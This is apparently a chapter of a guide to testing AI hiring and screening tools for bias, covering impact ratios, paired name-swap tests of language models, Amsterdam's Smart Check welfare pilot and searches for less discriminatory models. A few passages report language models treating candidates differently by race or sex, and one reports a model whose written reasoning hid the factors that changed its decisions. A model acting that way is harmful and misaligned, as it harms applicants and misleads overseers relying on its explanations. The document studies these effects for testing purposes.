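With 900 people per group, the programmer could be fairly confident that a gap exists, but she would need about 10,000 per group to be fairly confident that the ratio is below 0.8.

Comparing false negative rates takes more applications than these totals suggest, because only suitable people count towards the rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50%, she needs about 385 suitable people per group. If a quarter of applicants are suitable, she needs 1,540 applications from each group, which her plan for 2,000 would cover. She would have to repeat the test for each kind of job.

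### The four-fifths rule

The 80% threshold, or four-fifths rule, comes from the 1978 guidelines. US enforcement agencies generally do not treat a ratio above it as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is popular because it is easy to calculate.

The four-fifths rule works badly in small samples. If the tool's true shortlisting rate were 20% for both groups, chance alone would put one group's observed rate below four-fifths of the other's in about six out of ten tests with 40 people per group. With 2,000 per group, this would almost never happen.

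In very large samples, a tool can pass the rule despite a gap that is certainly real. Suppose the tool processes 500,000 applications from each group and shortlists 20% of group A and 16.2% of group B. The ratio is 0.81, which passes, but group B gets 19,000 fewer places on the shortlist. A test of statistical significance has the opposite weakness, because at this scale it would flag rates of 20% and 19.8%, a difference few people would consider a reason to withdraw a product.

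The rule also compares only acceptance rates. A tool that accepts 95% of group A and 77% of group B has a ratio of 0.81, although it rejects people from group B more than four times as often.

The guidelines allow for some of these problems. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance. When the numbers are too small, agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records, agencies may infer adverse impact if it employs unusually few people from the group. The programmer should therefore report the ratio, its interval and the number of people affected.

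Under one provision, if an employer's whole hiring process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not examine its separate parts. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 could therefore escape attention at an employer whose interviewers happen to favour group B. This could mislead the programmer, who sells to many employers and cannot count on their interviewers to cancel out her tool's errors.

The guidelines may not last much longer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared them unconstitutional in June, and the EEOC plans to rescind the parts that interpret the law. According to the National Law Review, the agency expected to act in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposal went to the White House for review. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the federal personnel office has already removed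 the guidelines from its own rules, effective 31 July.

Experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact anyway. The statute is still in force, and New York's mandatory audit uses the same ratio. The threshold was always a convention, and a gap of 25,000 places a year matters as much to the people who lose them whether or not a federal agency labels it.

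### Small groups that overlap

The 1978 guidelines require records by sex and by race but not by combinations of the two, so an employer could follow them and miss a gap like the one for Native American women in New York's example.

Each combination is smaller than the groups that make it up. Suppose a test covers 10,000 people, including 200 from a small combined group and 4,000 from the group with the highest selection rate. If their selection rates are 15% and 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.05, so even a test this large cannot show that the gap is real. There are also many more comparisons to make. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and three age bands make 42 combinations, and the lowest of 42 ratios will often look alarming by chance.

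Averaging can hide gaps in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data, so it does not solve this problem. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses a 2024 study of race and gender in CV screening by language models. The 2024 study had averaged its results across models or occupations.

The programmer can do better by collecting extra applications from the smallest groups or combining several months of data for the same kind of job. She should publish the counts beside the ratios so that readers can see when one more selection would substantially change a ratio. For a group of 17, a person can read every application and judge whether the rejections make sense.

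### Paired tests for language models

Many newer hiring tools consist largely of a language model with instructions. If the programmer's tool is one of them, she can run an experiment that is impossible with real applicants. She makes two copies of a CV that differ only in the name or pronoun and gives both to the tool. If the tool accepts one group's names more often over thousands of pairs, the names must be the cause. This test needs no group labels and no judgement about who is suitable, and she can run it before anyone has applied.

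In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models for unequal treatment. They invented candidates for about 6,000 real job postings and made 24,024 pairs, each with one name common among Black Americans and one common among white Americans. The models answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should get a telephone interview.

Most pairs reveal nothing, because both candidates receive the same answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the answers differed in 1,396 pairs. The white name won in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, so the gap was:

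(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test shows whether such a split could be due to chance. It takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts one, squares the result and divides by the number of split pairs: 509² / 1,396 = 186. If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20. The four pairs from each posting are not independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings to calculate their intervals, and the result held.

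Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues consider both directions unfair. A tester should therefore look for gaps either way, and repeat the test whenever a supplier replaces the model inside the product.

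#### Bias that appears only in a realistic test

A clean result from a simple paired test may not hold once the prompt includes a real employer's instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models plain hiring tasks with an instruction not to discriminate. The gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was small, under 2 percentage points in the four open models. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as an employer might. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

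With these additions, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the instruction against discrimination remained. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. These gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture were responsible, but the gap remained about as large after they removed those phrases.

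Small changes to the test had effects that were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the instructions included Meta's details and the models answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the instructions also limited selection to the top 10%. That last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

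An employer could not have detected this unequal treatment by reading the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

The exact gaps may not apply to a product on sale today, because the models are now old, the CVs all came from information technology, and the instructions lacked detailed job descriptions. But the experiment changed the instructions while holding the models fixed, so it is good evidence that a simple test can miss a large effect. It also limits what can be concluded from Gao and colleagues' results. Their postings named the firm and the place but did not describe the firm's culture or limit selection to the top tenth, so a model that showed no gap in their tests might still show one inside a product.

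Karvonen and Marks also tried a remedy. They compared a model's internal activity on texts about different groups, found the direction in which it differed, and shifted the activity to the midpoint between the groups while the model judged CVs. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which the programmer will not have if she rents a model from a large AI company.

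#### Removing names does not hide the group

Deleting names from CVs before the tool processes them may not prevent unequal treatment. Karvonen and Marks found that models could still favour candidates for having attended a college with many Black students. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 CVs that had no names, listed the same language (English), and differed only in a short section on community activities and interests. The models identified the intended background, such as Chinese or First Nations Australian, about 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 100% when the clues were obvious but fell to between 9% and 69%, depending on the model, when the clues were faint.

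The models could guess candidates' backgrounds, but Chen and Xiao found little sign that this affected the models' scores. Scores for candidates from minority backgrounds differed from those for otherwise identical Anglo candidates by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Deleting names therefore does not reliably hide a candidate's background, but a model that can infer it does not necessarily discriminate.

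#### The form of the answer

Chen and Xiao also showed that a test can create an apparent gap between groups. When they made models choose between two CVs, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo candidate, which would be a serious disparity in a real product. But the models mostly picked whichever CV came first, and they also favored CVs that included the extra section, whatever it contained. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

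Chen and Xiao treat the 0.39 as an artefact of the test, which is right for a tool that scores each applicant separately. But a tool that must fill a shortlist of ten has to choose between nearly equal applicants, and whatever breaks the ties decides who gets an interview. The programmer should therefore ask the model for the same kind of answer in the test as in the product, and present the CVs in random order in both.

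#### Different answers to the same CV

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times with each of four models. They compared the top five candidates for each job in every run with the top five by average score. In a typical run, other candidates replaced 29.6% of the average top five with GPT-6 Luna and 18.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Ties at the cut-off explain part of this turnover.

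Neither model showed a statistically significant effect when the researchers changed names or stated a candidate's sex, ethnicity or origin. But GPT-6 Luna's score for an unchanged CV typically varied by about 4 points out of 100, which could easily hide a small but steady preference. JEV, a much more stable model that returns probabilities instead of text, showed significant effects, but none larger than 0.37 points.

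The fourth model, Laya, gave identical answers every time, but adding a name or a line about the candidate's background still pushed between 12% and 24% of its top candidates out of the top five. This happened for every group, including the baseline groups. If the researchers had compared each altered CV only with the original, they might have mistaken this for discrimination. A tester should compare one name with another and run each CV several times.

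#### What a paired test leaves out

A paired test comes close to measuring disparate treatment, because it shows whether a sign of group membership changes the decision. It cannot detect most disparate impact. If the tool marks down applicants for career breaks, it will treat a man and a woman with the same break identically, but it may still reject many more women, because more women have taken such breaks. The programmer therefore also needs a test for disparate impact.

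The pairs also have to be believable. De Souza Santos and colleagues note that changing a sensitive attribute can produce unrealistic cases and false alarms. If a tester changes Emily to James but leaves the captaincy of a women's rugby team on the CV, the tool may react to the contradiction rather than to the change of gender.

### How a test can mislead

A vendor who chooses the fairness measure after seeing the results can almost always find a flattering one. In the example with base rates of 30% and 20%, the vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of suitable people in each, while omitting the impact ratio of 0.67. A hostile critic can likewise pick a measure that makes the tool look unfair. Even if the tool is perfectly fair, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least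 one "significant" gap.

Testers can correct for the number of comparisons they make. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so they also applied a stricter significance threshold, the usual 5% divided by 14. Under that threshold, two of the nine gaps that favoured Black names were no longer significant. The correction works only if the tester reports every comparison, which the panel can check against a written plan.

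Another mistake is to test only the model instead of the whole product. A hiring tool also includes the software that extracts text from a CV, the programmer's instructions and the cut-off for the shortlist. Suppose the model's scores are normally distributed, with an average of 60 for group A and 58 for group B and a standard deviation of 10 in each group. An employer that shortlists everyone above 50 would have an impact ratio of 0.94, while one that shortlists only those above 80 would have a ratio of 0.61. Both use the same model, so neither could predict its ratio from the model maker's fairness report alone.

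Raman and colleagues make a similar point about speech recognition, which is less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. In a court, the software's mistakes can enter the official record and influence a judgment. The researchers therefore do not set one numerical standard, such as the 80% ratio, for general-purpose models. They ask the companies that build products on these models to test the products in use.

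The programmer should send her test CVs through the finished tool, using real employers' instructions and the cut-offs they intend to use. Even then, she will not know whether recruiters follow the shortlist or overrule it more often for one group. She cannot learn this from old applications, because the recruiters who handled them never saw the tool.

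## Trying the system on real cases before full release

Besides leaving out recruiters' reactions, stored data may cover different kinds of applicants from those the tool will assess after release. The programmer tests her tool on last year's applications from employers with good records, but the employers who sign up later may attract more career changers or more applicants with foreign qualifications. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI for fetal ultrasound and found that only 27 had tried the software at a hospital that had not supplied training data. Accuracy at those hospitals fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points.

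A change in the base rate, the share of cases that deserve a flag, can make a system's flags much less reliable. Suppose a fraud detector catches 60% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the sound ones. In a test set of 1,000 applications, half of which deserve investigation, it flags 450 and is right about 300 of them, or 67%. If only 7% of the next 1,000 real applications deserve investigation, the same detector flags 321 and is right about 42, or 13%.

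People also change their behaviour once a tool is in use. Recruiters may rely on a shortlist too much or too little, and applicants find out which phrases get a CV through.

### A silent run, then a live one

Developers can look for these problems in two stages. In a silent run, or shadow mode, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but decision-makers don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in the British health service. Software read patients' X-rays, but radiologists did not see its findings, so its mistakes could not delay anyone's treatment.

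A silent run tests whether the tool works with the people and base rates it will encounter in use. Because staff don't see the tool's output, the run can't show how they will respond to it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run can measure accuracy, speed and technical failures, but not whether the software saves pathologists any work. Finding that out requires a pilot, in which staff act on the output.

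*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking the model before the silent run. If developers keep changing the model, the results describe a version that no longer exists. Silent runs are most familiar in medicine, but even there, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that they vary widely and lack formal guidance.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

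Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' initial screening of welfare applications and select which ones to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of its investigations. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

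The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its code. Smart Check combined 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, into a risk score. None of the features stated the applicant's sex or nationality. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56, and an employee then checked whether it deserved an investigation.

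The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could learn to flag foreigners more often too.

#### Four measures of one model

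Lighthouse Reports compared the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Of the whole group, what share did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
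| False positive rate | Of the people with sound applications, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants, while the false discovery rate makes it look biased against Dutch ones. The city chose the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations do harm, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw that rate as measuring the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

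The choice is defensible and practical. The city could calculate the false positive share by checking only the people the model flagged, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others had sound applications. But the false positive share can understate the risk to an honest applicant. The table's figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications. If the city had brought both groups' false positive shares to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with sound applications and 26% of the Dutch applicants with sound applications.

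#### A test without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, but their findings did not affect the applicants. This was close to a silent run, except that the applications were already on file.

By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Pulitzer Center adds that it was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

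The team tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others in training. Among cases labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the sound cases. This weakened any link the model had learned between signs of a migration background and a suspicious application.

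On the test data, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap widened too. The city later said its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

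#### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications, nearly 1,600, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The model's bias reversed and was now in the same direction as the caseworkers'. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The system also led to more investigations, although the city had hoped for fewer, and flagged applications were barely more likely to deserve investigation than before. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

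Chance may explain part of this result. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. The 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from 8% lower to 61% higher. The pilot gave the city good reason to doubt that the correction had worked, but it may have been too small to establish a new bias against women.

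The analysis has other limits. Data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent it their tests and received only totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from the published ones by more than rounding could explain, although the overall pattern was the same. The pilot's dates are also uncertain, since *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, puts it between April and July.

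In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city abandoned the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. By the city's rough estimate, it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

### Fairness at a new site

Smart Check is one model in one city, so its reversal could have been due to chance. Medical researchers can test this more carefully because they can train thousands of models and try them on patients from other hospitals.

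Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from other hospitals. The models that were most accurate in Boston were generally the most accurate elsewhere, but this was not true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a characteristic such as age or race, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston were weakly related to the gaps elsewhere.

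A model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy patients wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at nearly the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston images, it wrongly cleared sick women 3.2 points more often than sick men. Its errors increased for both sexes, but much more for women, and a hospital that relied on the Stanford result would not have expected this.

Corrections like Amsterdam's are unreliable too. In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) built models to predict which heart failure patients would die in hospital. They trained some on records from Boston and others on Stanford records from 2016 to 2019, then tested them all on 37,008 Stanford hospital stays from 2021 to 2024. They tried four ways of giving smaller racial groups more influence in training, including a form of reweighting.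 None consistently made the models better at ranking patients by risk within each group, and some made them worse.

In one type of model trained in Boston, the benefit of reweighting depended on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50% risk, reweighting raised the share of deaths caught by up to 3 percentage points in some groups. The gain vanished when Kumar and Rose chose the cut-off that gave the best accuracy in training. They also tested the equation that doctors currently use. Its predictions were correct for 93% to 96% of patients because few patients die, but it caught none of the deaths in any group. Comparing only the share of deaths missed in each group would therefore have made the equation look perfectly equal.

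Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested another popular remedy, collecting more data. Using records from 12 American hospitals, they added patients from one hospital to the training data of another. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but accuracy for patients in the "other" ethnic category nearly always fell. Adding data from the hospitals with the most patients from a particular group did not reliably help that group.

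A mismatch in base rates was a main obstacle. Tan and colleagues point out that such a mismatch limits how accurate a model can be. If a model predicts an outcome for 50% of a group and it happens to only 7%, the model must be wrong about at least 43% of the group. The gap in base rates between Smart Check's training cases and the city's ordinary applications was about that large, and it was visible before the pilot.

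These studies used X-rays and hospital records, so they can't be used to predict how much a gap will change when a hiring tool reaches a new employer. They do make it harder to dismiss Amsterdam's result as a fluke. They also show how rarely developers check. None of the 78 fetal ultrasound studies set a fairness threshold in advance, and none tested a correction on new patients as they arrived.

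### Whether Amsterdam's safeguards worked

Some of the people involved see Smart Check as a success for careful testing. The city found the harm after about 1,600 applications and ended the pilot before the tool came into routine use. In their view, the lost money paid for that discovery, and the alternative was a biased system running for years, as in other Dutch cities. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

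Others think the city should never have built it. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, told the city in March 2022 that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should end. It wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that even if reweighting helped migrants overall, the model could still treat migrant women unfairly.

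The pilot supports the first view on a narrow point. It revealed that the correction failed, which nothing the city did beforehand had shown. But it also put applicants through needless investigations, and some of them could have been spared. The city knew that its training data contained far too many problem cases, and a silent run on incoming applications would probably have revealed the excess flags before they hurt anyone.

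The Participation Council argued that the city should not treat every applicant as a suspect, and no error rate can settle that question. The poor results therefore do not prove the critics' broader claim. A model with a better cut-off and better labels might have done well, and the council would presumably still have objected. Its objection was a matter for ethical review, where the city partly listened and dropped age and several other variables after the council's comments. The city then went ahead without the council's support, so the most basic disagreement was still unresolved by the time of the pilot.

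Cancelling the tool did not make the system fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds this hard to accept, because returning to the old process was also a decision. The evidence justified stopping this version, but because of a flaw in the pilot's design, it cannot show whether applicants are better off without the tool.

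#### The lost comparison with caseworkers

Lighthouse Reports says that Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the model's screening with theirs, but Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application at the same time. The register's description may reconcile the accounts. Employees handled every application, but only after the model had labelled it, so their decisions were not an independent test of what caseworkers would have done alone.

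The city still had its earlier figures for caseworkers, but those came from different applicants. If more people with complicated finances applied in the summer of 2023, both the model and the caseworkers might have made more mistakes. Nobody can now tell whether the model was worse or the cases were harder.

Random assignment would have solved this. The city could have sent half of the applications to Smart Check and half to caseworkers who saw no scores. The same investigators could then have judged the flagged applications from both halves without knowing which process had flagged them. Deciding by lot who faces an algorithm puts neither group at a known disadvantage as long as nobody knows which process is worse, though some people object to it. It also produces the evidence needed to justify choosing one process over the other.

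### A pilot for the hiring tool

The programmer's tool has passed its fairness test on old applications, and eight employers have agreed to try it for customer service jobs only. In the EU, the rules on real-world testing would also apply. She locks the tool and gives her review panel the plan below before the tool processes any new applications.

In the silent run, the tool scores about 1,280 applications over four weeks, for one vacancy at each employer, while recruiters choose candidates without seeing the scores. Independent recruiters then judge whether each applicant is suitable. If a quarter of the applicants in the old data were suitable but only a tenth of the new ones are, she has the same problem as Amsterdam and must reset the cut-off and repeat the silent run.

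The live pilot lasts three months and covers five vacancies at each employer, with 160 applicants per vacancy, for a total of 6,400 applications. On the last day she switches the tool off, and it stays off while the panel studies the results, so the pilot cannot become a permanent service by default.

Within each vacancy, a random half of the applications go to the tool. The other half, the comparison group, go to the employer's recruiters, who work as they did before. If applicant groups A and B are equally large and a quarter of the people in each are suitable, the tool and the recruiters will each screen 400 suitable people from group A and 400 from group B.

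An independent recruiter reads all 6,400 applications without knowing who or what screened them. At the same speed and pay as in the fairness test, this takes 320 hours and costs $16,000. For each group, the programmer also records how often employers reject people on the tool's shortlist.

The panel, not the programmer, receives the counts and can end the pilot, because the programmer has a product to sell and would be tempted to wait for better numbers.

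| Result | What happens |
|---|---|
| The tool rejects CVs that it could not read | The programmer switches it off that day and tells the panel |
| Halfway through, the tool misses suitable people in one group at least 15 points more often than in the other | The panel ends the pilot |
| Halfway through, the tool misses suitable people in either group at least 15 points more often than the recruiters do | The panel ends the pilot |
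| At the end, the gap between groups is more than 10 points | The tool fails |
| At the end, the gap is between 3 and 10 points | The panel may extend the pilot once, by another 6,400 applications |
| At the end, the gap is 3 points or less | The results go forward to the decision on release |

The halfway limit is loose because each group has only 200 suitable people by then. If the tool misses 40% of suitable people in both groups, chance would produce a gap of 15 points or more in only about two of every 1,000 pilots. A true gap of 30 points, the size found in the programmer's first trial, would almost certainly trigger the rule. Checking every week against a tighter limit would catch problems sooner but also stop many sound tools by chance.

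The final limit is strict because the measured gap could be off by about 7 points in either direction. She promised a true gap no larger than 10 points, so the measured gap can be at most 3. A tool with no true gap would meet this limit only about three times in five, which is why the plan allows an extension. Doubling the number of people would reduce the margin of error to about 5 points, and the panel could then accept a measured gap of up to 5.

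These numbers are reliable only for large groups. If only 20 applicants in the pilot belong to a group, the panel should read those applications itself and report no ratio for that group.

**Redress.** Applicants keep the notice and the right to a human reader that the programmer promised in her impact assessment. The independent readings also protect applicants who don't ask for a human reader. If the tool misses 40% of suitable people, it will wrongly reject 320 during the pilot, or about eight per vacancy. Employers agree to wait until the independent recruiter has finished before choosing whom to interview. The people missed by the tool or by the employer's own recruiters then join the shortlist. Reading eight more applications takes a recruiter 24 minutes.

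Some mistakes will surface only after an employer has filled the job. The employer must then tell the applicant what happened and guarantee them an interview for its next similar vacancy. The programmer pays the applicant a fixed sum that the panel set before the pilot began. She sets the money aside at the start because a pilot that ends badly may leave her with no customers.

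## Deciding whether to release, and checking again afterwards

Suppose the hiring tool fails its pilot. It misses 52% of the suitable applicants in group B and 40% of those in group A, a gap of 12 percentage points when the plan allowed at most 10. Its impact ratio is 0.75. The programmer can repair the tool and test it again, switch to another version, restrict its use, or drop it.

A repair makes sense if someone can find the cause. The independent recruiter has identified 208 suitable people in group B whom the tool missed. If many of them had career breaks, the programmer can change how the tool treats breaks. She then needs new applications for the retest, because a repair designed around those 208 people will look good when tested on them. She also needs another pilot, since Amsterdam's correction worked on stored data but failed in live use.

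Restricting the tool works when the software can recognise the cases it handles badly. The tool could send every CV with a career break to a recruiter, or recommend people for interview without hiding anyone else's application. She should build such limits into the software, because a busy employer may never read the manual.

The panel should drop the tool if no version meets the limits or if its purpose is wrong. If the pilot showed that recruiters missed suitable people in group B more often than the tool did, the panel might allow a restricted release instead. It should record this as an exception and leave the original limit in place.

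### Searching for a less discriminatory version

The programmer can look for a less discriminatory alternative even if nobody can explain the gap. Two models can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that, with some effort, a company can almost certainly find a model with a smaller gap than its first one.

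The simplest search is drop-one analysis. A developer removes one input, such as the length of the applicant's last job, retrains the model, and checks its accuracy and the gap between groups. She then puts that input back and removes the next. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) studies how American lenders test for discrimination. Most of the people in the study who described such searches named drop-one analysis as their main method.

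Drop-one analysis takes little computation, but it misses a lot. If two inputs carry the same information, the model can rely on the second when the developer removes the first, and the gap remains. For a tool with 15 inputs, this method tests only 15 of the 32,767 possible combinations. Some lenders train thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, then choose the one with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough.

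Critics object that such a search could go on forever, and in theory they have a point. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) proves that the general problem belongs to a class with no known efficient method, but argues that this is unlikely to make the search impractical.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat the question as one of cost. A developer should stop when the improvement she expects from one more model is worth less than the model costs:

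stop when expected reduction in the gap ≤ cost of one more model / value of reducing the gap by one point

If each version costs the programmer $50 and she values a one-point reduction in the gap at $1,000, she stops once another version would probably narrow it by less than 0.05 points. She can't know exactly how much another version would help, so the method calculates an upper limit from the versions she has already trained. She can show the result to a court or a client as evidence that she searched long enough.

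Hays and colleagues tried this on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Among models trained in the same way, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Training about four million models cost an estimated $165 in computing. Their samples had only 3,000 records, and models trained on larger datasets would probably vary less and cost more to train.

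Testing more versions also increases how much chance is likely to inflate the best result. Suppose the programmer tests 60 versions on 2,000 people per group and every version has a true impact ratio of 0.75. If the chance errors were independent, the best-looking version would typically show a ratio of about 0.88. Versions tested on the same applicants have partly correlated errors, so the real exaggeration would be smaller, but the best-looking version would still need to be tested on new applicants.

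### How much accuracy to give up

Suppose two versions hold up on new applications. Ranking accuracy here means how often a version scores a suitable applicant above an unsuitable one.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 80% | 79% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Shortlist places a year, group A | 100,000 | 94,100 |
| Shortlist places a year, group B | 75,000 | 80,900 |

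Version 2 puts one more pair in every hundred in the wrong order and moves about 5,900 places a year to group B. Whether the programmer adopts it depends on how much accuracy she is willing to lose.

| Loss she accepts | Lowest acceptable accuracy | Version she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1 |
| 1% of the current accuracy | 79.2% | 1 |
| 1 percentage point | 79% | 2 |
| 2% of the current accuracy | 78.4% | 2 |

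Even "1%" can be read in two ways, which give opposite answers. Some definitions are stricter still. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether any less discriminatory alternative exists, and it counts a version as an alternative only if it is at least as accurate for both groups.

Upstart is an American company whose AI model helps banks and investors make personal loans. Two advocacy groups worried that its use of borrowers' education was discriminatory, and the three parties appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) identified an alternative model that would have narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants. It would have increased the number of accepted loans by 3.7% but reduced the lenders' and investors'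 expected profit by 3.6%. That estimate assumes that Upstart's existing model was right about every borrower. Another alternative would have brought every tested group to a ratio of at least 0.90, but the monitor did not recommend it, and it would have reduced expected profit by 12.2%.

The monitor doubted that small losses in accuracy would last. In a separate experiment, an alternative model scored 8.9 points worse on Upstart's error scale for loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse for loans from early 2019. This was not a clean test, because the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove.

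When Relman Colfax's final report of the same title came out (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the recommendations, but it and the monitor still disagreed about how to compare the accuracy of two models. The monitor would accept an alternative model if its accuracy fell within the range that chance could produce for the existing model. Upstart instead compared the two models directly and measured the uncertainty in the difference in accuracy.

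These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the hiring tool. In a test on 4,000 applications, 1,000 of them suitable, chance could move version 1's accuracy by about 1.8 points either way, so version 2's one-point loss is well within that range. But both versions score the same applicants, and if they mostly make the same mistakes, much of the chance variation cancels out. The margin on the difference might then be only 0.8 points, and the loss would count as real. The monitor's own range was also narrower, covering about 68% of chance results. By that standard, version 2 would need 79.1% accuracy and would miss it by a tenth of a point.

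A direct comparison is the better way to find out whether version 1 is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. To judge that, Relman Colfax suggests looking at how much accuracy loss the company accepts in other situations. If it keeps using a model until its accuracy has fallen by 5%, it can hardly call a 1% loss for the sake of fairness unacceptable.

An alternative model must also be fair to other groups. The monitor would have rejected one that helped Black applicants but created a significant new gap for women or older people.

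### Adjusting the results of a finished model

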